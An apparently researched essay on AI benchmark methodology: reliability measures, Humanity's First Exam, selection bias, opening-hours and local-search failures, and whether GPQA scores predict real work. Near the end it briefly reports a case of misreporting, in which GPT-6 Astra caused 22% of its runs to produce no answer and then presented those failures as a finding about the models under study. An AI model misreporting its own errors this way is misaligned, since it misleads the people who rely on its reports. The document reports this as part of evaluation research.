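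The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, it chose "drive" in only one of ten attempts.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend asking questions in pairs. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home. A model that understands the situation should switch to "walk", while one that always recommends driving will now be wrong. Their measure of this is selectivity:

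*S* = *p*(cautious choice when it is needed) − *p*(cautious choice when it is not)

A model that always says "drive" scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, some of which differ by a single word, such as "couch" and "lamp", and tested ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice almost every time it was needed, the best result of the ten. But it also made that choice in 18% of the cases where it was not needed, so its selectivity was 0.82 and it ranked fourth. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first with 0.88. The people who checked the pairs scored 0.87, but that figure is slightly inflated because the same ratings helped decide which pairs to keep.

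A single trick question is weak evidence of what a model can or can't do. The model may get it wrong because of the surrounding text, or get it right because a habitual response happens to fit the question.

### Ability and reliability

Two measures separate what a model can do from what it does every time. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in every one of *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

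pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

A model that is right 97% of the time has about an 88.5% chance (0.97⁴) of being right four times in a row. Its chance of being right at least once in four tries is more than 99.9999% (1 − 0.03⁴).

Errors often aren't independent, because a model may be more likely to get some questions wrong than others. The table compares two imaginary models that are both right 97% of the time.

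| Model | pass@4 | pass^4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on any question 3% of the time | almost 100% | 88.5% | 11.5 points |
| Always fails on the same 3% of questions | 97% | 97% | 0 |

The model in the top row can solve every question, but not reliably. The other model always fails 3% of the questions and always solves the rest. Asking each question five times and taking the most common answer would cut the top model's error rate to about one in 4,000, but it wouldn't help the other model, which would repeat the same wrong answers. A large gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore suggests that a model has an ability but uses it unreliably, while a low pass@k suggests that it lacks the ability.

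A model can also fail to show an ability for reasons other than chance. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a test made of impossible requests, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water, surrounded by numbers that could prompt a calculation. In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but went along with the request anyway. Models that had gone along with such requests often answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact without the original task. In those cases they had failed to apply the fact, and repeating the original question might not have revealed this.

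### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough test of reliability on easy questions so far is Humanity's First Exam (HFE), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure the "ceiling" of a model's ability and hide the "floor", which is what a user can count on every time.

HFE has 544 prompts covering 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, recognising colours and following rules exactly. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

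Kelly and colleagues began with simple mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new seed prompts that were not online. A seed had to meet three conditions:

- It tests a single skill, so that a failure shows what went wrong.
- At least one of five models made at least one mistake on it in four attempts. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.
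- Reviewers judged it easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and likely to make a failure by a leading model look absurd.

The neon sign doesn't fit the first condition very well, since it requires reading, counting letters and naming colours.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, adds that at least three out of four people answered each seed correctly. The models answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The main measures are:

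- **pass@1**: the share of prompts answered correctly on a single attempt.
- **family pass^4**: the share of families in which the model answers all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, so that one mistake in 16 answers loses the family.
- **family pass@4**: the lenient counterpart, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once.
- **Family Reliability Gap**: family pass@4 minus family pass^4.

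The top five of the 18 models score 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but average 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest family pass^4 score at 92.4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 73.7%, and the weakest model scores 18.6%. With only 136 families, the margin of error on the best score is four or five points, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

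The top models' mistakes are concentrated in a few families, and the models are very reliable on the rest, which explains the gap between 97% and 85.8%. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The top models do much better than that, so the gap isn't the result of small random errors adding up.

GPT-6.2 Astra answers 2.2% of prompts wrongly on a single attempt and fails the strict test on 7.6% of families. If nearly all its mistakes fall in those families, it gets about 29% of the answers in them wrong (2.2/7.6). The model might be unreliable, occasionally failing any of the prompts in such a family. But a similar rate (25%) would result if it always failed one of the four prompts and never the others, which would look much more like a missing ability.

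The Family Reliability Gap may not distinguish these cases. Among 12 models, the lowest family pass@4 was 98.5%, even though they included the model that scored 18.6% on the strict measure. This suggests that one right answer earns credit for a whole family. If so, a model that can never solve one variant still counts as having the ability, and the gap will overstate unreliability. Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 for each prompt separately would be a better test.

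Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the top models made fewer mistakes than the raters did. The raters' mistakes were probably mostly careless, and someone who took more time might get all 16 answers right. But to test whether people have a reliability that models lack, researchers would need to have people answer all four versions several times and score them by the same rule as the models.

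### Where the remaining mistakes are

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% to miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so these figures imply that models are at least about twice as likely to get an image prompt wrong as a text prompt.

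Kelly and colleagues also find that more reasoning helps much less with images than with text and symbols. This fits the clock experiments, in which models that reasoned at length often did no better. The finding also suggests that many of the failures aren't lapses of common sense like the car-wash mistake, since a model that miscounts mugs may still understand the question.

### Choosing questions that models fail

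HFE's scores don't show how often models make mistakes on ordinary simple tasks, because a question could enter the test only if a model had already failed on it. Suppose a company has 10,000 easy questions. Its models always answer 9,900 of them correctly and get the other 100 wrong a fifth of the time, so their overall error rate is 0.2%. If the company keeps only questions on which it has seen a model fail, it will keep nearly all of the 100 and none of the rest. Its models will then get 20% of the test wrong, a hundred times their error rate on all 10,000 questions.

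HFE's filter is milder than that. Five models get four attempts each, and at least one of the 20 answers must be wrong. A question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time would still have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of meeting that requirement. Some questions therefore got in because of chance mistakes, and models will do better on them when retested even if they haven't improved. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over six months, and this effect may explain a small part of it.

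SaliTrap was much more selective. It tried each question on a strong model, and if the model spotted the trap, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. Li and colleagues fixed their pairs before testing any model on them. Four models took both tests.

| Model | Cautious choice when needed (Li and colleagues) | Trap avoided (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 44.5% |
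| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 41.2% |

Both tests concern unstated practical conditions, but they give very different impressions of these models. Selection explains only part of the difference, because the tasks also differ. Li and colleagues offer two options, one of which is right, while a model can avoid a SaliTrap trap only by refusing an impossible request. Wu and colleagues say their test does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

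Question selection can also affect the ranking. A test tends to be hardest for the models used to choose its questions, and perhaps for later models from the same companies. HFE's panel had two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, whose models now hold the top two places on pass@1. This may have given OpenAI's models a small advantage, though probably not enough to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of almost 19 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on family pass^4.

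There is a good case for choosing questions that models sometimes fail, because rare mistakes then become common enough to study. If the true error rate on simple tasks is 0.2%, a random sample of 544 questions would produce about one mistake per run, and the designers would learn almost nothing about which model is more reliable or what goes wrong. Kelly and colleagues also point out that people can automate many tasks with a model only if they are confident it won't fail. Google is asking the public for more everyday questions that models still get wrong, so future versions will probably use questions chosen in the same way.

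The resulting score comes from questions on which models had already slipped up, so it isn't an ordinary error rate. Rojas warns that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail on most multi-step tasks. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would fail more than half of 23-step tasks. But most steps in an office task are probably easier for models than the questions behind the 97% figure.

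Hard tests can have the same problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert questions, excluded any question that the leading models could answer. GPQA instead selected for questions that skilled people from other fields got wrong. Part of the reversal between people and models from GPQA to HFE therefore comes from how the designers chose the questions.

### Consistency on GPQA

Reports of GPQA scores usually give average accuracy over one or more runs. Kelly and colleagues criticize standard benchmarks in general for typically reporting pass@1 or pass@k. Pass@k would especially inflate scores on GPQA, because a model that guessed at random among four options would have a pass@4 of 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

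An average of 95% doesn't determine pass^4, the share of questions a model answers correctly in all four attempts. If the model always fails on the same questions, pass^4 is also 95%. If its mistakes are spread evenly over all the questions, pass^4 is 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%, so it gets almost a fifth of the questions wrong at least once in four attempts. The experts' average is also about 81%, but the two figures aren't equivalent, because the experts answered each question only once and might have changed some of their answers if asked again. Testers who already run GPQA Diamond many times to get a steadier average could calculate pass^4 from the same answers.

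Testing whether models also handle changes in wording would take more work. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found that rewording questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU lowered six models' accuracy by seven points on average, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. For a GPQA version of HFE, specialists would need to write three variants of each question, changing a molecule or a starting condition so that the same reasoning led to a different answer. A model that solved the original and all three variants every time would be much more likely to understand the chemistry than one that got 95% on the published questions.

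## Opening hours and other facts tied to a place and a time

A GPQA question has the same answer every day, so a model can learn everything it needs to answer it in training. The answer to "Is this pharmacy open now?" can change within the hour. The pharmacy may have changed its hours after the model's training ended, and a small shop's hours may not have been in the training data. To answer, a model has to find the right branch, look up its hours for that day, allow for public holidays, and check the hours against the current time there.

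*TIER* (2026), a paper on training models to use several tools in sequence, shows a model's reasoning about a request for open French restaurants nearby. The model plans to get the current time and the user's location, search for restaurants, keep the French ones and filter them by opening hours. A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong.

Suppose the pharmacy normally closes at 18:00 but closed at 16:00 today because of a public holiday. At 16:30 a model says it is open. At least four different faults could produce this answer.

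| Source of error | What happened | How a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | The model recalled the normal hours from training | Run it again with a search tool |
| Search | It found the normal hours, or another branch's | Read the pages it retrieved |
| Present time | It didn't know, or ignored, today's date or time | Put the date and time in the question |
| Reasoning | It had the right time and hours and still said "open" | Supply all the facts and ask again |

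How to interpret a wrong answer therefore depends on which tools the model had. Without a clock or a search tool, a model can't know the time or today's hours, any more than a person could in a room with no window, clock or phone. A wrong answer then reflects missing information and isn't evidence about the model's reasoning, although a model that answers confidently when it can't know makes a separate mistake. If the model had both tools, the fault lies in how it searched or reasoned, unless the published hours were wrong. RecoRadar's *Thanksgiving hours* (2026), a blog post by a company with a commercial interest in such checks, describes a store whose holiday hours were right on Google and Bing but wrong on Apple Maps, and a customer who arrived to find it closed.

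### When the model has all the facts

The best evidence on reasoning comes from a study of March 2026 that gave models all the facts they needed. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, introduced a benchmark called BOULDER, with eight tasks for a travel assistant in Cambridge, England:

- the total price of a group's train tickets
- the total price of a hotel booking
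- the last train that arrives before sunset
- the average time between trains
- which restaurants are open during a given period
- the distance from a hotel to a restaurant
- whether one place is north, south, east or west of another
- the shortest walking route around several sights

Each task has 100 problems, each in two forms. In the isolated form, the model gets one message with the question and the relevant data. In the dialogue form, the model plays a travel assistant with instructions and a list of tools, and the question comes after a few turns of conversation in which the assistant has already retrieved the same data. A third version of the test also limits the reply to two short sentences.

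All eight models did worse in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score over the eight tasks fell from about 0.94 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. The average for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, fell from 0.88 to 0.37. The two-sentence limit made little further difference, because the models already gave much shorter replies in conversation.

The drop was smaller for opening hours than for most other tasks. The table shows precision, which is the share of a model's listed restaurants that were correct.

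| Model | Isolated question | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96% | 88% |
| Command A 111B | 86% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 83% | 65% |

On distances, by contrast, all eight models scored almost 1 on isolated questions and 0.40 or less in conversation. Some answered that they couldn't calculate a distance, although they had just received the coordinates, and others guessed a round number of miles. So part of the overall gap comes from models not attempting the calculation.

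To find the cause, Kartáč and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Merging the conversation into a single message generally raised scores, and removing the tools often did too. Adding a few turns to the isolated question lowered scores, and telling the model to be a friendly travel assistant lowered them for about half the models. In conversation, models often gave the answer first and then justified it, while on isolated questions they usually reasoned before answering.

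Oddly, with a few turns of conversation added to the isolated question, Claude's precision on opening hours fell to 25%, although it scored 93% in the full travel-assistant version. A model that couldn't compare times would have failed both, so the 25% probably reflects how Claude responded to that format.

Precision also ignores restaurants that the model wrongly leaves out. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly listed two restaurants for the period from 12:45 to 17:15, then rejected a third because it was "only" open from 09:30 to 22:30. That reply would have perfect precision. Claude once left out a restaurant as closed on Thursdays, although the data it was given included Thursday hours. The true error rates are therefore probably higher than the table suggests.

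The study shows that models can have the right hours and the right date and still get the answer wrong. Kartáč and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which they considered too slow and expensive for live conversation. Long reasoning may keep those models from answering first and justifying the answer later.

### Open throughout, or open at some point?

One mistake in the study may be partly due to the wording of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find Italian restaurants in central Cambridge that were open on a Monday between 12:30 and 18:15. It listed Ask, open from 09:00 to 20:00, and Pizza Express, open from 12:30 to 18:00. Pizza Express is open for most of that period but closes 15 minutes before it ends.

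If a restaurant opens at *a* and closes at *b*, and the user asks about the period from *s* to *e*, then

open throughout: *a* ≤ *s* and *b* ≥ *e*

open at some point: *a* < *e* and *b* > *s*

length of overlap: min(*b*, *e*) − max(*a*, *s*)

For Pizza Express, the overlap is five and a half hours, from 12:30 to 18:00. It fails the first test because 18:00 is earlier than 18:15, but it passes the second.

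Kartáč and colleagues count the answer as wrong because restaurants had to be open for the entire period. This requirement is explicit in their sample question, and if it was also explicit in Gemini's, the model made a mistake. But Gemini's reply contains only the phrase "between 12:30 and 18:15". Someone who phrases the question that way may just want a late lunch, in which case Pizza Express is a good suggestion. Unless the question's wording rules out one reading, an error rate partly measures how often the model's reading of "between" differs from the tester's.

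Other errors in the study can't be explained in this way. The table applies three readings to four restaurants that models suggested.

| Restaurant's hours | Period requested | Throughout? | At some point? | For at least an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, 09:00–20:00 | 12:30–18:15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Pizza Express, 12:30–18:00 | 12:30–18:15 | no | yes | yes |
| Sitar Tandoori, until 22:30 | 22:30–23:45 | no | no | no |
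| Maharajah Tandoori, 09:00–18:00 | 06:30–09:00 | no | no | no |

Gemini suggested Sitar Tandoori, which closes just as the requested period begins. Qwen3 235B was asked for places open for at least an hour, but it suggested Maharajah Tandoori, saying it would be open "for a brief moment" at 09:00. The restaurant wasn't open even that long.

Once someone has chosen the reading, a short program can make the comparison reliably. *Spatial-Agent* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a place is open at a given local time. It handles shops that never close and bars that open at 23:00 and close at 02:00. The formulas above fail for such bars because the closing time is a smaller number than the opening time. Giving a model this tool can prevent many of these errors, but the model still has to pass it the right place, date and time.

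### Knowing the time and using it

A model has no internal clock, so it can only guess the date from its training data unless the developer includes the date in its instructions or gives it a tool that returns the time. Some models now reliably call such a tool but then ignore the result.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* with conversations that resume after a long gap. In one of them, a user has booked a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant's notes mention fasting and bringing documents. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The notes haven't changed, but the appointment was a month ago, and nobody has recorded whether the user went. A good answer wouldn't tell the user to prepare for the check-up.

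The study collected 940 responses from five models. When the question didn't include the date, four of the models checked the clock in 93.5% of cases. The fifth, an image-and-text model called qwen3-vl-plus, almost never did. But in 42 of 92 responses written after the appointment, models that had checked the clock still treated the appointment as upcoming.

In a wider set of 346 responses, which includes cases where the researchers supplied the time, 342 included written reasoning that mentioned that the appointment had passed. Of these, 116 still ended with advice to prepare for it. The same four models had each answered at least 69 out of 70 direct questions about dates correctly in a separate test, so they could do the arithmetic.

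Supplying the information in a more finished form reduced the error:

| What the model received | Treated as upcoming without this help | With this help |
|---|---|---|
| The current date in the question | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| The result of a clock check | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A statement that the date had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

This is strong evidence that some models fail to use information they have. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B gave 111 of the 116 contradictory answers, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave none in 84 responses. However, the conversations were artificial and all in Chinese. The notes also included an old plan to rest "tonight" and continue the next day, which made it easy for a model to copy advice that no longer applied.

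For a shop in another country, the model also has to convert the time. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) tests this with GeoTemp, a set of about 330,000 questions covering 289 places in 37 time zones. A typical question gives the date and time in one city and asks for the time in another. For example, when it is 10:33 on a June morning in Novokuznetsk, Russia, it is 04:33 in London. Harder questions ask what time it will be in the second city several hours later.

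The best of eight open models, Llama 3 70B, was right almost every time when it only had to add hours to a time in one place. It got 56.1% right when it had to convert a time from one place to another, and 33.4% when it had to do both. These results are from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 generations, so they don't show how well current models convert times.

They are still useful for separating missing knowledge from failed reasoning. Both kinds of conversion question need the same facts about time zones, and the model could add hours almost perfectly. If it had combined these skills as well as it used each one alone, it should have scored about 56% on the harder questions too. Most of the fall to 33.4% must therefore come from combining the steps. When Holtermann and colleagues supplied the time zones, scores rose mostly for places whose time zones the models already knew, which suggests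 that the models had the facts but did not use them.

### Looking up real places

Searching adds new mistakes, because the model may find the wrong business or misunderstand the question. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, said a bakery in Ontario would soon close for good. According to CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery 'panicked'* (2026), it had confused the bakery with one of the same name in Illinois. In another case, relayed by World Journal's *谷歌AI誤稱餐廳將永久歇業 店主出招馴服*, a customer searched for a California restaurant's closing time that day. Google's AI replied that the restaurant would close permanently in March 2027 and recommended dishes for a last meal. The owner and his son needed about two weeks to get this corrected.

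The answers can also differ between users. An Ohio bookshop lost sales while at least one customer saw a Google summary that listed it as permanently closed and gave the wrong street number. When a reporter searched for the shop, the summary listed it as open, according to News 5 Cleveland's *'We're open'*. Stories like these show what can go wrong but not how often, because news outlets don't report on correct opening hours.

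VOYGR tried to measure this in February and March 2026 with its *LLM Local Search Benchmark*, which used 345 requests about places in more than 50 cities. VOYGR is building a service that checks whether businesses recommended by AI are open, so it gains if such errors look common. It also used Google's Gemini as the judge, although Gemini was one of the systems tested.

With web search, GPT-5.2 scored 90.7 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 85.9 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro 80.4. Search raised scores for finding places by 10 to 21 points. Without search, Claude recommended five yoga studios in one district of Portland, Oregon, four of which didn't exist. But all seven setups, with and without search, gave advice on booking a table at a permanently closed restaurant in Buenos Aires.

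VOYGR says that even the best system recommends a place that is invented, closed or in the wrong area 8% of the time. This figure may be too high. It equals 100% minus GPT-5.2's accuracy score of 92%, but the scoring rule counts each such place twice in the denominator. If these places were the only reason for the lost points, a true share of about 4% would produce that score. VOYGR includes checking hours among its tasks but publishes no separate score for it.

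Two other tests from 2026 offer some related evidence, though neither was specifically about opening hours. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) gave one commercial model identical requests with search on and off to isolate the effect of search. The results suggest that models invent providers mostly where the web has little information about individual businesses. Search also changed which real providers the model recommended. An audit by the research firm Empirank checked what an OpenAI model with search said about 182 local businesses. PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses openai recommended carried a wrong claim audit finds* reports that the evidence contradicted at least one claim for 20 of them. The auditors couldn't settle 479 of the 1,257 claims, so the true number of businesses with a wrong claim could be much higher.

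*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is the most informative study of recent models with tools. It simulated six cities using real data on 1,376 places. Nine models could search for places, plan routes, and check the weather and whether a business was open. In the simplest search tasks, a model had to find a place that met several conditions, such as a quiet vegetarian café within ten minutes' walk that takes reservations. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded 38.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both score about 95% on GPQA Diamond, succeeded 26.9% and 30.4% of the time, respectively.

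To pass a task, a model has to satisfy every condition and may also need to have looked up the evidence for its choice, so these percentages don't show how often models answer questions about hours correctly. A person in a hurry might fail many of the tasks too. But the researchers had checked that the models' tools could supply the necessary information, so most failures can't be due to missing information. A language model sorted the failures by main cause and attributed 37.3% to claims about places that the evidence didn't support and 20.4% to searches that didn't match what the user wanted.

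LiveGeo also has 149 tasks in which something changes while the model is working, such as a restaurant becoming unavailable while another extends its hours. For three models, the researchers compared average success under different conditions:

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 21.9% |
| The model is told about every relevant change | 16.3% |
| The model has to discover the changes itself | 7.2% |

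Having to discover the changes accounted for 9.1 of the 14.7 points lost. The other 5.6 points were lost even when the model knew about every change, though some tasks may also have become harder after the change. Models made at least 70% of their searches in the first third of the available time and often didn't check again. Across all nine models, those that had to discover the changes saw every relevant one in only 14.1% of runs. In 36.4% of those runs, they described the changes correctly but still made the wrong decision. The study of resumed conversations also found that noticing a change didn't guarantee a sensible response.

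These studies show that recent models can fail at both searching and reasoning when the information is available. They provide much less evidence of how often these failures affect simple questions about opening hours. None of them tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and none reports how often a model with both a clock and live search gets real shops' hours wrong. The closest to this is a very small test by RecoRadar, in which all five AI answers gave a Kansas City museum's holiday hours correctly.

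## Whether benchmark scores predict performance at real work

Researchers often pick small tasks, such as reading a clock or checking a shop's hours, because models get them wrong. A defender of GPQA could treat these failures as exceptions if GPQA scores predicted how well models do the work people want from them. This would be criterion evidence, the kind that first led people to accept Binet's intelligence scale, and it could also justify interpreting GPQA scores broadly.

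### Few models with nearly the same score

Researchers can check whether a benchmark predicts performance at real work by comparing models' scores with how well they do the work. An employer checking a hiring test this way might have several hundred applicants, but researchers have far fewer models, especially if people have to grade the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would probably miss a moderate relationship. Many models are also closely related, such as GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

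The best models' GPQA scores also hardly differ, which weakens their correlation with any other measure. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. It is familiar in university admissions, where entrance exams can look like poor predictors of degree results because applicants with low marks were not admitted.

Suppose a model's score at some job is half its GPQA score, plus or minus five points for everything GPQA doesn't measure. Six imaginary models might then have these scores:

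| Model | GPQA | Job |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 |
| B | 60 | 35 |
| C | 80 | 35 |
| D | 92 | 51 |
| E | 94 | 42 |
| F | 96 | 53 |

The correlation between GPQA scores and job scores is 0.92 across all six models but 0.17 among D, E and F, although the same rule produced every score. The four-point GPQA difference between D and F adds only two points to the job score, and the other influences on that score are large enough to hide this effect.

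### Longer tasks

The most favourable evidence comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared an early version of the index with models' "time horizons", as measured by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a task usually takes a person when the model can complete tasks of that length at a given success rate. METR's tasks are mostly in software.

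Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between the combined score *C* and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. Their line is equivalent to

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

GPT-4o's *C* of 1.77 gives about seven minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 gives about three hours. The exercise was then repeated with single benchmarks in place of the combined score. The measure of fit, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

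| Predictor | *R*² with log time horizon |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath (about 10 models) | 0.97 |
| Combined score | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | below 0 |

GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was better than the typical benchmark at predicting the length of software tasks that models can complete, and not much worse than a combination of 38 benchmarks.

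The exact ranking means less, because even the combined score had only about 26 models with known time horizons, which left roughly ten for checking the line. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems and should be among the best predictors, yet its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. That looks more like noise from a small sample than a fact about software. Ho and colleagues put little weight on FrontierMath's 0.97, because a close fit is easy to get with so few models.

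Release date probably explains part of the fit, as it does for correlations between benchmarks. The time horizon is also a benchmark result, based on tasks with a clear test of success, so the fit is evidence that benchmark scores predict performance on longer tasks, but not yet that they predict performance in a job.

Restriction of range limits how far the result applies to current models. Let *r* be the correlation in a varied group, and *u* the spread of scores in a narrower group divided by the spread in the varied one. If the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation in the narrower group is

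*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

An *R*² of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. Among models whose scores vary one fifth as much, the correlation would fall to 0.33. GPQA could therefore have predicted time horizons well in 2025 and still be of little use for choosing between the best models of late 2026. It is still reasonable to say that a model scoring 90% can usually handle longer software tasks than one scoring 50%.

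### New problems with definite answers

A high GPQA score would mean little if models had only learned to answer published questions with four options. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in physics. They collected 50 research calculations from specialists, asking for ones whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. In one problem, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the solver must find the width of the first disturbances that form just above the plate, with no answer options to choose from. The solver has to set up a simulation, run it, and measure the result.

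The models could write and run programs, and they attempted every problem with and without web search.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would generate it. None of the other models solved it either. Graders initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors in them. This is strong evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the specialists' answers would have repeated their mistakes. The process could still favour the model slightly, since nobody had the same reason to recheck a wrong official answer that the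 model matched.

The problems were unpublished but not entirely new, since contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some parameters, such as using four dimensions instead of five. Some contributors had used AI while working out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks. Each model also had only one run, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 90%. These limitations don't change the main result that skill at set science questions extends to new calculations that take specialists hours.

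That supports Burnham's narrow claim about GPQA, that a model with a high score will do well on other self-contained, graduate-level questions, and goes somewhat beyond it. But two models with similar scores near the top of an easier test can differ greatly on a harder one. On *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra scores 90.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 88.2%. On TheoPhysEval, with web search, they score 98% and 54%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests use different set-ups and TheoPhysEval depends heavily on running programs, but the *Physics* scores alone would have suggested that the models were almost equally capable.

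Chandra and colleagues don't conclude that models can do theoretical physics on their own. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has built a theory, found a question worth asking, and turned it into a calculation. If the question proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is nearly as interesting. The team's impression, from experience rather than measurement, is that current models are poor at this and tend to propose problems about dull details.

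Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a machine-learning training technique that would match the improvement from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement. The result covers only one technique, an excellent one that most human researchers would presumably also fail to match, so it may be a harsh standard. But the task had a clear numerical goal, so vague instructions can't fully explain the difficulty, and finding a method seems to be much harder for these models than applying one.

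### Work without an answer key

In February, Anson Ho, who led the study of time horizons, tried to have AI models do parts of his job at Epoch AI, and they failed every task. His colleagues then turned the idea into a regular test. It covers routine staff work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Most office work has no answer key, so graders check the output against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

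In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average in tasks from Epoch AI's work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also gives them similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 164 and 166. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that a month later their successors were roughly tied on the index, but Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the work requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. None of the six models tested reached the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

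A correlation can be strong even if one pair of models doesn't fit it. In the example with six imaginary models, the overall correlation is 0.92, although D and E are nine points apart at the job, in the reverse of their benchmark order. But two models with nearly equal index scores were 17 points apart at work, so a near-tie on benchmarks isn't a good reason to expect a near-tie at work. If a well-built index of dozens of benchmarks can miss a difference that large, a GPQA score certainly can.

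The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks were selected, as with Humanity's First Exam. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. The result therefore describes the work that remains for people at Epoch AI, not the share of all its work that models can do.

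In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of replies so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A capable student might also set the limit too low, but a supervisor would expect the student to notice that this caused the missing answers. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks requiring judgment.

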